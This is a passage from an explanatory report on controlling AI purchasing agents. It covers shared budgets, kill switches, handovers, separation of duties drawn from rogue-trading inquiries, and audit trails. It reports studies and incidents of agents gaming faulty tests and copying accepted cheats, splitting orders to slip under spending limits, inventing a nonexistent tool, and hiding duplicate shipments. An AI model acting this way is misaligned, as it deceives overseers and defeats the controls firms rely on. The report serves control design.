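If a connection fails and an agent gets no answer, it may send its request again. The unique number lets the service recognise the repeat. Without it, the service would refuse the second request because only $2,000 is free, and the agent might give up a purchase for which the service had already reserved the money. If the budget were larger, the service would reserve the money twice.

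Releasing money too early is more dangerous. Suppose the first agent crashes after sending its offer, and the service frees the $8,000 after an hour of silence. A second agent reserves the money, and then the first supplier accepts. A reservation therefore has to last at least as long as the offer it covers. If nobody knows whether the agent sent the offer, the service should keep the money reserved until someone checks the sent mail.

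The procedure works only if agents cannot bypass it. An agent with its own email account and company card could skip the first step, so the software that sends offers and payments has to refuse any that lack a valid reservation.

A simpler method is to divide the limit in advance. The SEC describes a broker that gives a customer a $1 million limit across five exchanges by setting a $200,000 limit at each. The broker may not raise the limit at one exchange to make up for an unused limit at another. This method needs no communication between the exchanges, and it keeps working if one of the checks loses its connection. But like the separate caps for twenty agents, it can block a purchase that the shared budget would cover.

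Brokers may use several separate control systems, but SEC staff wrote in the regulator's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that brokers have to coordinate those systems. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that still rely on stand-alone controls without considering them together.

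### Spending authority in agent-payment systems

Payment systems designed for agents attach limits to the permission to pay. In the first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, the agent passes on a payment credential with an allowance that specifies a merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first released the same month, uses signed permissions called mandates. Users who are present for a purchase approve the exact goods and price. To let the agent buy something later without them, they can sign a mandate that sets conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.

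Limits like these are useful because software outside the agent can enforce them, and the expiry time cancels any permission that the agent forgets about. But each limit covers only one purchase or task. Three agents with valid permissions for $8,000 each can still overspend a shared budget of $10,000, unless the firm reserves the money before it issues each permission. The permissions also cover only payments, so they don't stop an agent from emailing a supplier to order $8,000 of valves on 30 days' credit.

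### How much an agent can lose before it stops

Suppose a faulty agent loses money at a steady rate r, and the firm takes a time T to notice and stop it. The loss is then:

loss = r × T

If the rate varies, the loss is at most the highest rate multiplied by T. Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million.

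A firm can use the same formula to choose its limits. If an agent may commit no more than $1,500 an hour and someone reviews its work every four hours, it can make up to $6,000 of unwanted commitments before the review. Halving the hourly limit or reviewing twice as often would cut that to $3,000. The hourly limit is more dependable than the review, since software applies it even when the reviewer is on leave. The total exposure limit also caps the damage, so if only $2,500 of the budget is free, the agent can't commit $6,000.

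The formula leaves out, among other things, the time it takes to stop an agent after someone notices a problem. Citigroup's trader noticed a problem at 09:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the basket, and didn't succeed until 09:10:30. Those three and a half minutes were a quarter of the time the orders were live. If the purchasing firm needs half an hour to cut off its agent, the $6,000 becomes $6,750.

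The rate may also rise while people work on the problem, as it probably did when Knight's technicians removed the good code. An estimate based on the first few minutes would then be too low.

Knight's loss also did not all have to arise within the 45 minutes. The $460 million is what it ultimately lost on the unwanted shares, including any losses after the router stopped. A fuller formula adds the cost of dealing with whatever is left:

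loss ≤ highest rate × (time to notice + time to stop) + cost of closing what remains open

For a purchasing agent, that last cost might be cancellation fees or the loss on reselling surplus valves. The firm may lose less than the full amount of an unwanted commitment, since it may be able to return the goods. Neither formula includes harm to others, such as the investors who got worse prices because of Knight's trades.

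The formulas are least useful for a single irreversible act, which no review is quick enough to catch, and for mistakes that nobody ever notices. If the agent forgets a $200 monthly subscription and nobody notices, the loss each month is small but T has no limit.

### The cost of tight limits

A manager might object that limits tight enough to be safe would make an agent useless. Suppose an agent places 50 orders a day, of which two are above $5,000 and 30 are above $500, and a person takes five minutes to approve each order above the limit. With a limit of $5,000, approvals take ten minutes a day. With a limit of $500, they take two and a half hours, and the firm might do better to have that person place the orders.

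Very tight limits may not be safer. A person who has to approve 30 orders a day, nearly all of them fine, will probably start to approve them without reading. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order that triggered a soft block and that a supervisor review those reasons, which would be manageable for two orders a day but not for 30.

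Varying the limits helps more than loosening all of them. An agent reordering a standard part from a regular supplier at last month's price could have a high limit, while one dealing with a new supplier could have a low one. The firm can also raise a limit temporarily for a large purchase. The software should then restore the old limit automatically, because temporary changes can stay in place too long. FINRA found brokerage firms that had no procedure to make sure temporary increases ended, and Citigroup's 15% threshold, an emergency measure, lasted more than two years.

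Money reserved for offers that later fail can still block good purchases. A firm has to accept either some blocked purchases or occasional overspending.

### Small acts that add up

The opposite objection is that an agent can do great harm without exceeding a limit. Knight's trades, for example, were about 100 shares each. An agent might also split a $9,000 order into two of $4,500 to stay below a $5,000 limit. It may do this without any harmful intent, because it treats a refusal as an obstacle and looks for another way to complete its task.

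The firm can catch split orders by adding up everything an agent has ordered from one supplier, or for one job, over several days. The total should cover a rolling period, such as any seven consecutive days. If a weekly limit of $5,000 instead resets every Monday, an agent can commit $5,000 on Sunday and another $5,000 the next day.

Even under a rolling limit of $5,000 a week, an agent can spend $260,000 a year on things the firm doesn't need. One remedy, suggested by the automatic switch-off in RTS 6, is to stop the agent after a set number of purchases until a named person has looked at the whole list. That person should see the total and a comparison with what the workshops requested, because someone asked only to approve "20 more orders" may again click without checking.

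These measures only partly answer the objection. A limit restricts how much an agent can commit, but somebody still has to judge whether the purchases were worth making.

### What a stop leaves behind

RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet executed. They must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held positions worth about $6.65 billion that it had to close.

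The regulation addresses this problem by requiring firms to have other ways to manage their outstanding orders and positions when a system is down, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. They must test these arrangements every year.

Stopping half of a transaction can be worse than stopping all of it. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled out. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got 2 million shares of it into the closing auction, but they did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A purchasing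 firm could also be left with an unmatched commitment if it blocked its agent's order for valves but not the agent's promise to deliver them to a customer.

An agent that makes commitments by email leaves even more unfinished when it is stopped. Suppliers can still accept its open offers, and their replies will arrive in a mailbox that nobody reads. Invoices fall due with nobody to pay them. If the agent's reminders were the firm's only record of a delivery date, the firm may miss that date once the agent is switched off.

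So the firm needs two kinds of stop. In most cases, it can take away the agent's power to make new commitments but let it keep paying approved invoices and answering questions about existing orders. If the agent may be dishonest, or an outsider may have taken control of it, the firm should cut off all its access and have people or other software carry out the agent's promises.

### An orderly handover

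First, the firm freezes new commitments. It does this in the budget service, the payment system and outgoing mail, because an instruction to the agent may not reach its other copies or scheduled tasks. Incoming mail stays open, and someone has to read it.

Next, the firm lists what is still open. It starts with the ledger, then searches sent mail, bank records and suppliers' statements for commitments the ledger may lack. The agent can suggest where to look, but the firm needs to check its answers. Open offers deserve attention first, because a supplier may accept one and create a debt while the firm is still making the list.

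Then a named person decides whether to perform, transfer or cancel each item. Suppose the firm stops its agent on Monday, May 4:

| Open item | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An unanswered offer to buy seals for $800 | Cancel | Withdraw it before the supplier accepts |
| An engineer's visit promised for Friday | Transfer | Assign an employee and tell the customer whom to call |
| Valves delivered, with $12,000 due on the 20th | Perform | Pay the supplier on time |
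| Brackets ordered for $3,000 but not yet shipped | Cancel | Check the terms and get the supplier's written agreement |

Cancelling needs the most care. The firm may have to honour an agent's promise to keep the offer for seals open until a certain date, and cancelling the brackets after they have shipped could put the firm in breach. The budget service should hold the $3,000 until the supplier confirms the cancellation and any fee, since releasing it sooner would let another agent spend money that the firm may still owe.

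The firm remains responsible for an item after transferring it to another agent. The new agent should get the ledger entry and the original messages, because the old agent's summary may contain the error that led to the stop. Someone should also confirm that the new agent has accepted the item, or each agent may assume the other is handling it.

Some items will not yet fit any of the three choices. For example, if the firm and a supplier disagree about whether an order exists, the item needs an owner, a deadline and money set aside for the worst case.

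The old agent, or its replacement, should start buying again only after a named person approves it. Before that, the firm should check that the budget service's reservations and commitments match the list of open items. If the service shows $40,000 and the list comes to $43,000, the agent would restart with $3,000 that the firm doesn't have.

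## Independent checkers and the rogue-trading inquiries

Somebody has to decide whether a break is harmless, whether to raise a limit, and whether a stopped agent may start again. If the purchasing agent makes these decisions itself, or persuades the decision-maker, the controls give little protection. Trading firms guard against this with separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a transaction does not also record, confirm or settle it.

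### Splitting the job or adding a reviewer

Suppose the purchasing agent can only choose a supplier and propose an order. Separate software records the order, a warehouse employee counts the valves when they arrive, and a payments clerk pays only if the order, the count and the invoice agree. Each has a separate login and cannot do the others' work. If the agent invents an order, the clerk doesn't pay, because the warehouse has no count to match it.

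Adding a second reviewer is a weaker arrangement. The agent still places, records and pays for the order, but first sends a summary to a colleague or another agent for approval. The reviewer may notice a mistake in the summary but sees only what the agent included, and the agent can change the records afterwards. Adding more reviewers would help little if they all read the same summary.

Separation costs more because several people or systems have to handle each order. It also fails if two of them collude, or if one does what another asks without checking. The official inquiries into three large trading losses describe how such failures happened at banks that had far more checking staff than most firms that will use agents.

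| | Barings | Société Générale | UBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised trading | 1992 to February 1995 | 2005 to January 2008 | December 2008 to September 2011 |
| Loss | £827 million, or £927 million with closing costs | €4.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Who should have caught it | A back office independent of the trader | The trader's manager and the staff who processed the trades | The trader's manager, operations and finance staff |

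### Barings and the trader who ran the back office

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings from 1992. Barings allowed him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, which should have involved little risk. For about two and a half years he also made large unauthorized bets on Japanese shares and bonds. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that by early 1995 he needed share prices to rise without much volatility and bond prices to fall. In the last two weeks of February, all of these bets lost money.

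His hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Over the next two months they grew to £827 million, more than twice the group's capital of about £350 million. A quarter of the gross losses came on a single day.

Britain's Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995, and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised the findings for Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1995). Leeson ran both the trading and the back office that processed it, so he controlled the records of his own trades. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that he give up the back office, but Barings did not carry out the recommendation. According to The Independent, senior staff held a series of meetings from October 1994 that led to no action.

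Barings' London office could have caught the losses without help from Singapore. It sent Leeson the money that funded them, but nobody there independently checked his requests or compared them with his known positions. Managers generally believed that Barings was lending the money to clients for trading. That would have meant loans of more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, yet the bank's credit committee had never considered them. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* adds that, according to Singapore's inquiry, the Barings group's securities company received details of the Singapore margin calls every day.

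The external audit did not make up for the failure to separate trading from record-keeping. Coopers & Lybrand Singapore, which audited the office's 1994 accounts, judged its controls satisfactory. Clarke told Parliament that this judgment was hard to reconcile with Leeson's double role. Keeping the records also put Leeson in a good position to mislead the auditors, and The Independent reports that he lied to them and shredded documents.

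The Singapore exchange also raised a warning. While Leeson was away in London, it asked about a shortfall in margin and about account 88888, where he was hiding his losses. Nobody in his office seemed to know anything about the account. The exchange's head of audit and compliance then wrote to a senior Barings manager in Asia demanding an explanation, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*.

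### The alerts at Société Générale

Unlike Barings in Singapore, the French bank Société Générale separated its traders from its middle and back offices. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's General Inspection department, describes how this arrangement failed.

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader in Paris, was supposed to take little market risk. In 2005 he began taking unauthorised positions on shares and hiding them behind fictitious trades that seemed to offset them. These positions stayed below about €140 million until the end of 2006. In 2007 he twice built up bets of about €30 billion that share indexes would fall, and ended the year with a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. In the first 18 days of January 2008 he bet €49 billion that the indexes would rise. His bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed that position, so its net loss after the 2007 profit was €4.9 billion.

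The inspectors defined an alert as an email exchange that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly, and they found 74 about Kerviel's activity. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10.

| Check that raised the alert | Alerts | Why staff went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk monitoring | 25 | They blamed recurring computer problems and made sure the figures returned to normal |
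| Monthly comparison of trading records with the accounts | 13 | They accepted Kerviel's explanations and corrections, and managers who heard about the problem did not react |
| Comparison of front-office and back-office trades | 10 | Nobody checked whether Kerviel's answers were true |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | They checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Comparison with other companies in the group | 5 | They accepted that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty |
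| All other checks | 14 | Various reasons, mostly that staff resolved the mismatch and closed the case |

Some of the anomalies were strange, including a trade due to mature on a Saturday and a comparison with a subsidiary that showed differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Staff mostly followed their written procedures, which required them to remove the discrepancy but often did not require them to verify the explanation or inform a manager. Kerviel could usually satisfy them by cancelling or changing the trade they had asked about, and he also produced seven forged emails.

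An assistant in the operations division was supposed to provide the first check on Kerviel's trades, but had entered almost 15% of the fictitious ones. On the last day of 2007, the assistant sent Kerviel an email with a profit figure in the subject line that was close to the inspectors' estimate of the hidden profit. The inspectors called this an indication of possible collusion, but could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. Whether or not the assistant knew about the fraud, other control staff treated the assistant's answers as independent confirmation. In one case, the assistant had asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged.

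Supervision was also weak. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody filled the role for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account, and by the end of the month he had a position of about €5.5 billion. The new manager, who had no trading experience, watched the team's net risk but did not regularly check the list of trades or the breakdown of profits. The inspectors said that looking at those records would have revealed the fraud.

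### The same eight trades, checked twice

The discovery began with eight fictitious trades that the bank checked twice in January 2008. On January 7, a risk report showed a very large exposure to a small counterparty. A support employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted not understanding his answer. On January 9, Kerviel said he had cancelled the trades. They disappeared from the report, and staff closed the case on January 10.

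The accounting department had meanwhile received a copy of the data on January 8, and the eight trades were still in it when the department calculated how much capital the bank needed. Staff began questioning Kerviel on January 15. One of them called him several times but could not understand his explanation. Even then, several colleagues thought the problem was technical, and the unit that checked trade documents reported receiving confirmations, which were forged. But the accounting staff took the matter to their managers, who demanded a signed contract or some other document that the bank's lawyers had approved.

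Kerviel changed his story and named another bank as the counterparty. On January 18 he sent a forged email to support this. That evening, a manager suggested calling the contact at the other bank, and Société Générale learned from the call the next day that the trade did not exist. By January 20 it had found the €49 billion position.

Kerviel gave poor explanations and forged evidence in both checks. The second check succeeded because the accountants had a copy of the records that he could not change, they kept pursuing the matter when they could not understand him, and somebody asked the supposed counterparty directly.

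### UBS after the warning from Paris

UBS had studied what happened at Société Générale. In July 2008 it reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading and found, among other weaknesses, that control staff did not challenge traders enough. The review also suggested a closer look at the business that dealt in exchange-traded funds. In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that communication and training had addressed the lack of challenge, and that a recent audit made the closer look unnecessary.

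Kweku Adoboli worked on UBS's exchange-traded funds desk in London. By then he had been hiding unauthorised trades for two years, though at much lower levels than in 2011. In the summer of 2011 he lost $2.3 billion, mainly on share-index futures. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the forerunner of the FCA, fined UBS £29.7 million in November 2012. A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and he received a seven-year sentence.

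The desk could hold a net position of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. It broke its limits four times between June 23 and July 15. On one of these occasions, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit and pointed out that it needed permission to exceed its limits. The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and neither the managers nor the finance staff asked for a detailed explanation.

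Reconciliation found some of the fictitious trades. One appeared as a break every day from mid-July until August, when Adoboli reversed it. A junior employee in operations accepted his explanation without analysing it or telling anybody more senior. On August 19 Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter the right trades and had entered others in their place. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not investigate properly. The month-end check for July showed a break of 209 million Swiss francs. A committee discussed it in late August and decided no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared the break on August 31.

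The FCA notice gives several reasons for this lack of challenge. The operations division saw its main job as helping traders clear breaks quickly, and some of its middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves. The desk had always produced many breaks, so junior staff expected them. In August, Adoboli also asked the finance staff to leave a total of $1.6 billion out of the desk's reported profits and losses while he supposedly corrected errors, and a junior controller agreed without questioning the requests.

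A reporting system meant to help supervisors had even simpler faults. When the desk moved to a new supervisor in April 2011, the reports on cancelled, changed and late fund trades kept going to the old one. The equivalent report for futures did not work until August 26, and after that it went only to the traders.

### Whether the checkers simply believed the trader

At UBS, and for many of the alerts at Société Générale, the checkers had the signals but accepted what the trader told them. That is a common lesson from these cases, but it is less accurate for Société Générale's 25 market-risk alerts, which staff blamed on computer problems, and least accurate for Barings, where London often did not ask for an explanation at all. According to the record of an École de Paris du management seminar on Barings, hardly anyone inside the bank raised an alert, because Leeson's reputation put him above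 suspicion. The internal auditors did warn about his double role, but not about particular trades.

Kerviel disputes that the bank's managers believed him. Mediapart reports that he insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they denied. The bank's inspectors found no sign that his superiors knew the size of his positions or how he hid them, but they did find that his first manager had tolerated smaller unauthorised intraday bets. If Kerviel is right, the main problem was that managers didn't want to stop a profitable trader, and a rule telling staff to check explanations would do little when managers prefer not to know.

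Some of the inquiries were also commissioned or paid for by the bank under investigation. Société Générale states that its special committee hired the accounting firm PwC to assess the control weaknesses, and that the French banking regulator carried out a separate inspection. At UBS, the FSA relied heavily on an investigation that it and its Swiss counterpart had requested and UBS had paid for. The Barings inquiry was independent of the bank, but it could not interview Leeson or obtain all the documents it wanted from Singapore, so it could not determine whether he had acted alone.

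### What the inquiries cannot show

Inquiries investigate disasters, so they leave out the traders who gave up when first questioned. In *Operational losses*, for example, Morat (2017) draws lessons from seven of the largest rogue-trading events in history. Suppose 100 traders hide a loss, and simple questions from the back office expose 97 of them within a week. The other three talk their way out and lose billions, and the inquiries into their cases conclude that the back office was too trusting. Those conclusions may all be true even though questioning the trader worked 97% of the time.

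Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Société Générale report lists 74 alerts about one trader, but not how many the same staff handled for everyone else. Suppose they handled 10,000 alerts a year, 40 of which came from a fraud. An employee who assumed every alert was an ordinary mistake would be right 99.6% of the time. If it took a day to investigate each alert thoroughly, the bank would need about 45 more people.

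This excuses the individual employees more than it does the bank. A single odd trade may be a typing error, but dozens by one person are a pattern that someone could have noticed by counting alerts per trader. At Société Générale, the alerts went to several departments, and Kerviel varied his methods so that he rarely had to answer to the same people. At UBS, a high count made staff less suspicious instead of more, because they got used to it.

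A fair test of a control would compare banks that had it with similar banks that did not, and would count near misses as well as losses. Banks' records of operational losses, which are losses from failures of people, processes and systems, leave out frauds that somebody stopped before they cost anything. Société Générale searched its other trading businesses for the same techniques and found no similar fraud. That is mildly reassuring about those businesses, but it doesn't show which control, if any, prevented fraud there.

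The two checks of Kerviel's eight trades are better evidence than a comparison between banks, because both checks involved the same trader and trades. They suggest that checkers should consult an outside party instead of the trader. But they are only one example, and the second group of checkers also had more time and a more urgent reason to persist, because the trades had distorted the bank's capital figures.

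### How much a second model adds

A firm with a busy purchasing agent may not be able to afford people for each stage of an order, so it may use a second AI model as the checker. The two models could still make the same mistakes, even if separate logins stop each from doing the other's job.

Suppose each checker misses a fraction m of bad entries, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The fraction that both miss is:

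m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 bad entries and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 10 of the same entries. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss about 55. If it is 1, they will miss the same 100, and the second checker will catch nothing the first missed. Two copies of one model that read the same documents are likely to have more correlated misses than a model and a warehouse employee who counts boxes.

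A firm can estimate how often two checkers miss the same errors by planting known ones. Suppose it plants 200 and each checker misses 20. An overlap of two suggests that their mistakes are unrelated. If the overlap is 15, the second checker catches only five of the 20 errors that the first missed. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including those caused by a misleading email as well as wrong digits, or the test will overstate how accurate both checkers are.

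### A reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats

Experiments with AI agents give some evidence on whether a model can check other models of its own kind. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests. An agent could honestly fail the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by making the test pass, for instance by having its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

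In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents doing the work, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model therefore caught a kind of misconduct that it often committed itself. This is the best evidence here in favour of AI checkers, but the main results do not include how much honest work the reviewer rejected, and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have stopped every cheat.

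The task also suited a checker because the cheat was visible in the code and the rule against it was clear. An AI checker is likely to do worse on questions of interpretation, as Zhang and colleagues' gate did when it had to judge which tasks were due.

A checker from another developer may help. When agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, every OpenAI model in the study cheated more than it did without that example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, who found in another setting that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A firm would therefore have to test the pair of models on its own work, because it can't assume that one developer's models are the safe choice or that two developers' models fail on different entries.

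AI checkers also have some advantages over the staff at UBS. They can read every entry, and they are not candidates for jobs on the trading desk. But they can develop a similar bias if the firm judges them by how quickly they clear alerts.

### How cheating spread after the reviewer rejected it

A checker can evidently be right about each piece of work and still fail to stop cheating. The reviewer rejected nearly all of the cheats. The 172 agents each saw one in the team's shared record, almost always labelled "rejected", and 59 of them (34%) then cheated too. In another of the experiments, 7% of agents who worked alone cheated, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways.

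Agents cheated much more often after seeing a cheat accepted than after seeing one rejected. In teams that shared a live record, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Even among lone agents who had seen no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence that said the system would accept work that passed the visible tests.

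In another experiment, a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the late correction helped, but most agents still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. When one member of a team had cheated and nobody had accepted the cheat, one warning cut the number who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

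A firm with several purchasing agents therefore has a reason to check work before it enters the shared record. Suppose one agent gets around a $5,000 limit by splitting an order in two, and the software marks both halves "approved". Other agents that read the record may learn the trick and see that it works. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it has passed tests the agents cannot see. Moving rejected orders to a file that only the checkers can read might also help, because other agents could no longer learn the method from the shared record, but Vaid did not test this.

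These results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments planted the first cheat and used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 34% and 94% figures should not be read as forecasts for purchasing. Cheating also did not always spread. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

### Closing an alert without asking the agent

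An AI agent can easily produce a fluent explanation, so its word is even weaker evidence than a trader's. Suppose the firm's software raises an alert because the agent has ordered 600 valves when the workshop asked for 400. The agent explains that 200 of them replace a faulty batch. This is plausible and may be true, but the checker should close the alert only after the workshop or the supplier confirms that the batch was faulty.

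Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because the checker can use its answer to decide where to look. If the agent names a delivery date, the checker can look up that date in the warehouse records. But the agent should not be able to choose the contact who confirms its account or supply the confirmation itself, both of which Kerviel could do until a manager checked by phone.

The agent also shouldn't be able to close an alert by undoing the entry. If it cancels the order for the extra 200 valves, the firm no longer owes for them, but it still doesn't know why the agent ordered them. The checker needs a copy of the entry as it was when the alert went off, and a reason for the cancellation.

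A firm can't investigate every alert this thoroughly. It can let software close small alerts that match an outside document, and have people investigate large amounts and agents with an unusual number of alerts. The firm should count an agent's alerts across all departments and all copies that share its instructions, since ten copies with one alert each may have the same fault. A checker who can't understand an explanation should have to escalate the alert instead of closing it. Under that rule, the case of the eight trades would have stayed open on January 10.

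Finally, the firm has to make sure its alerts reach someone other than the agent. A purchasing agent that manages the team's inbox could become the only reader of reports about its own orders, as the traders at UBS did. After every change of staff or software, someone can trigger a test alert and check who receives it.

### Sending an agent on leave

Account 88888 at Barings illustrates why trading firms make traders take time off. While Leeson was in London, the exchange's questions went to other people. Their ignorance of the account was a warning, but nobody at Barings followed it up in time. At Société Générale, a manager asked Kerviel four times about his reluctance to take holidays and each time accepted his reasons, which included his father's death. These examples show why leave might expose a fraud, but not how often it does.

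McCallum proposes purging or replacing agents, partly to stop them from accumulating too many "evolved behaviors". Vaid's experiments offer some support. Among agents that stayed in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, against 32% for those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. Starting fresh therefore seems to remove most of a bad habit an agent has picked up, though about a third of the fresh agents still cheated.

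An agent's notes can preserve a bad habit, as Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments could, but deleting them can erase the record of its promises. Lobstar Wilde's restart preserved its personality but not its knowledge of what it held. A firm that wants to keep its promises and get rid of bad habits needs a restart to preserve the knowledge of holdings rather than the personality.

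The firm can get most of the benefit of leave without deleting anything. It suspends the purchasing agent for one week, keeps the agent's files where nobody can edit them, and has a stand-in do the work. The stand-in receives all incoming mail and starts from the firm's ledger and the original messages, not from the suspended agent's notes. Ideally, the stand-in is a different model, which is less likely to repeat the suspended agent's misreadings.

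At the end of the week, the firm compares three lists: the ledger, the commitments the stand-in found, and those in the suspended agent's notes. If the notes mention a promise to buy brackets in June that is on neither of the other lists, the ledger has a gap, and purging the notes would have lost the promise for good. If a supplier asks the stand-in about an order that is on none of the lists, the suspended agent either forgot it or hid it, and a person should find out which before the agent comes back.

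During the exercise, the stand-in may misread a half-finished negotiation, and a supplier may get two different answers in the same week. A firm can reduce these risks by choosing a quiet week and requiring a person's approval before the stand-in cancels or changes existing orders. If the stand-in cannot work out what the firm owes even in a quiet week, the firm depends on one agent's memory, and it is better to discover this while that agent's files still exist.

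## Audit trails and outside review

A week's leave tests whether the firm knows what it owes today. A dispute over an order may start months after it was placed, when the firm has changed the agent's model and the manager who approved the agent's budget has left. The firm therefore needs an audit trail, a time-stamped record from which someone who took no part in the order can work out who placed it and who authorized it.

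### Four records of the same order

A firm that runs agents will have plenty of text about their work, but most of it is not an audit trail.

| Record | What it might contain about the valve order | What an auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An alert that the agent placed three orders in ten minutes | Anything about orders that raised no alert |
| Debugging log | A note that the mail server timed out and the software tried again | Who allowed the order, and what the supplier agreed to |
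| The agent's own account | "I ordered 400 valves, as the workshop requested" | Evidence that the workshop asked or that the order went out |
| Audit trail | The request, the permission to spend, the order and the supplier's reply, all under one order number | The agent's reasons, unless somebody saved them |

Monitoring helps people stop harm as it happens, but it may leave no lasting record. Engineers keep debugging logs to repair software and may delete them once the fault is fixed.

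The agent's own account is the easiest of the four to get and the least reliable. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), on agents that ran real vending machines in offices, includes a conversation with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent told an employee that it had a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped just before the purchase. It had no such tool. When the employee asked for details, the agent invented the tool's name, five inputs and a list of outputs. A list of tool calls kept by the harness would have settled the question immediately.

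### How US regulators follow a share order

An order for shares may pass through several firms in less than a second, and each firm sees only its own part. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that tracks orders for US shares and listed options from start to finish. The SEC required the exchanges to create it under a rule adopted in 2012, and they reported it complete in July 2024. Before the CAT, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators had to combine records from many sources, which was slow and prone to error. One older system, still in use, covers only completed trades, so regulators cannot use it to detect traders who place and cancel orders to mislead others.

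Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends 600 shares of it to one exchange and 400 to another. Each firm gives the order its own identifier and reports what it did. Broker A might report that it sent order A17 to broker B, and broker B might report that it received A17 and named it B52. The exchanges' reports refer to B52. The CAT's software follows these references from firm to firm and gives the connected orders a shared number. A regulator who looks up that number can see each time a firm received, passed on, changed, cancelled or executed any part of the order.

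The firms' clocks must also agree. Under FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017), brokers must keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of US standard time, or within one second for clocks used only to time orders handled by hand. They must synchronise the clocks before the market opens, check them during the day and log the results. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds, according to *CAT Alert 2020-02* (2025), a notice issued under the CAT NMS Plan, the exchanges' joint plan for the database.

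Even clocks that meet the standard can put events in the wrong sequence. If broker A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and broker B's is 45 slow, an order that takes 10 milliseconds to travel from A to B will seem to arrive 75 milliseconds before it left. The trail needs identifiers as well as timestamps, because the identifiers still link B's order to A's.

Regulators get the corrected and linked reports six days after a trade, under changes the SEC (2026) approved by order. That is soon enough for an investigation but would have been too late to stop Knight's router.

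A purchasing firm can copy the idea by using one order number on the workshop's request, the permission, the budget reservation, the email and the payment. Its suppliers have no duty to report to anyone, so the audit trail outside the firm depends on suppliers quoting that number on invoices and replies.

### What to record for each commitment

The order number should lead to a ledger entry that an outsider can understand without asking the agent.

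| Field | Entry for the valve order | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm's registered name | Several companies in a group may share one agent |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, copy 7, with the versions of its model and instructions | Other orders placed with the same versions may have the same fault |
| Authority relied on | Workshop request 118 and a permission to spend up to $15,000 | It shows who allowed the order and within what limits |
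| Counterparty | The supplier's registered name and account number | Two people or companies may use the same name |
| Terms | 400 valves at $30, delivery by the 14th, payment within 30 days of delivery, $600 to cancel | A summary may drop the fee |
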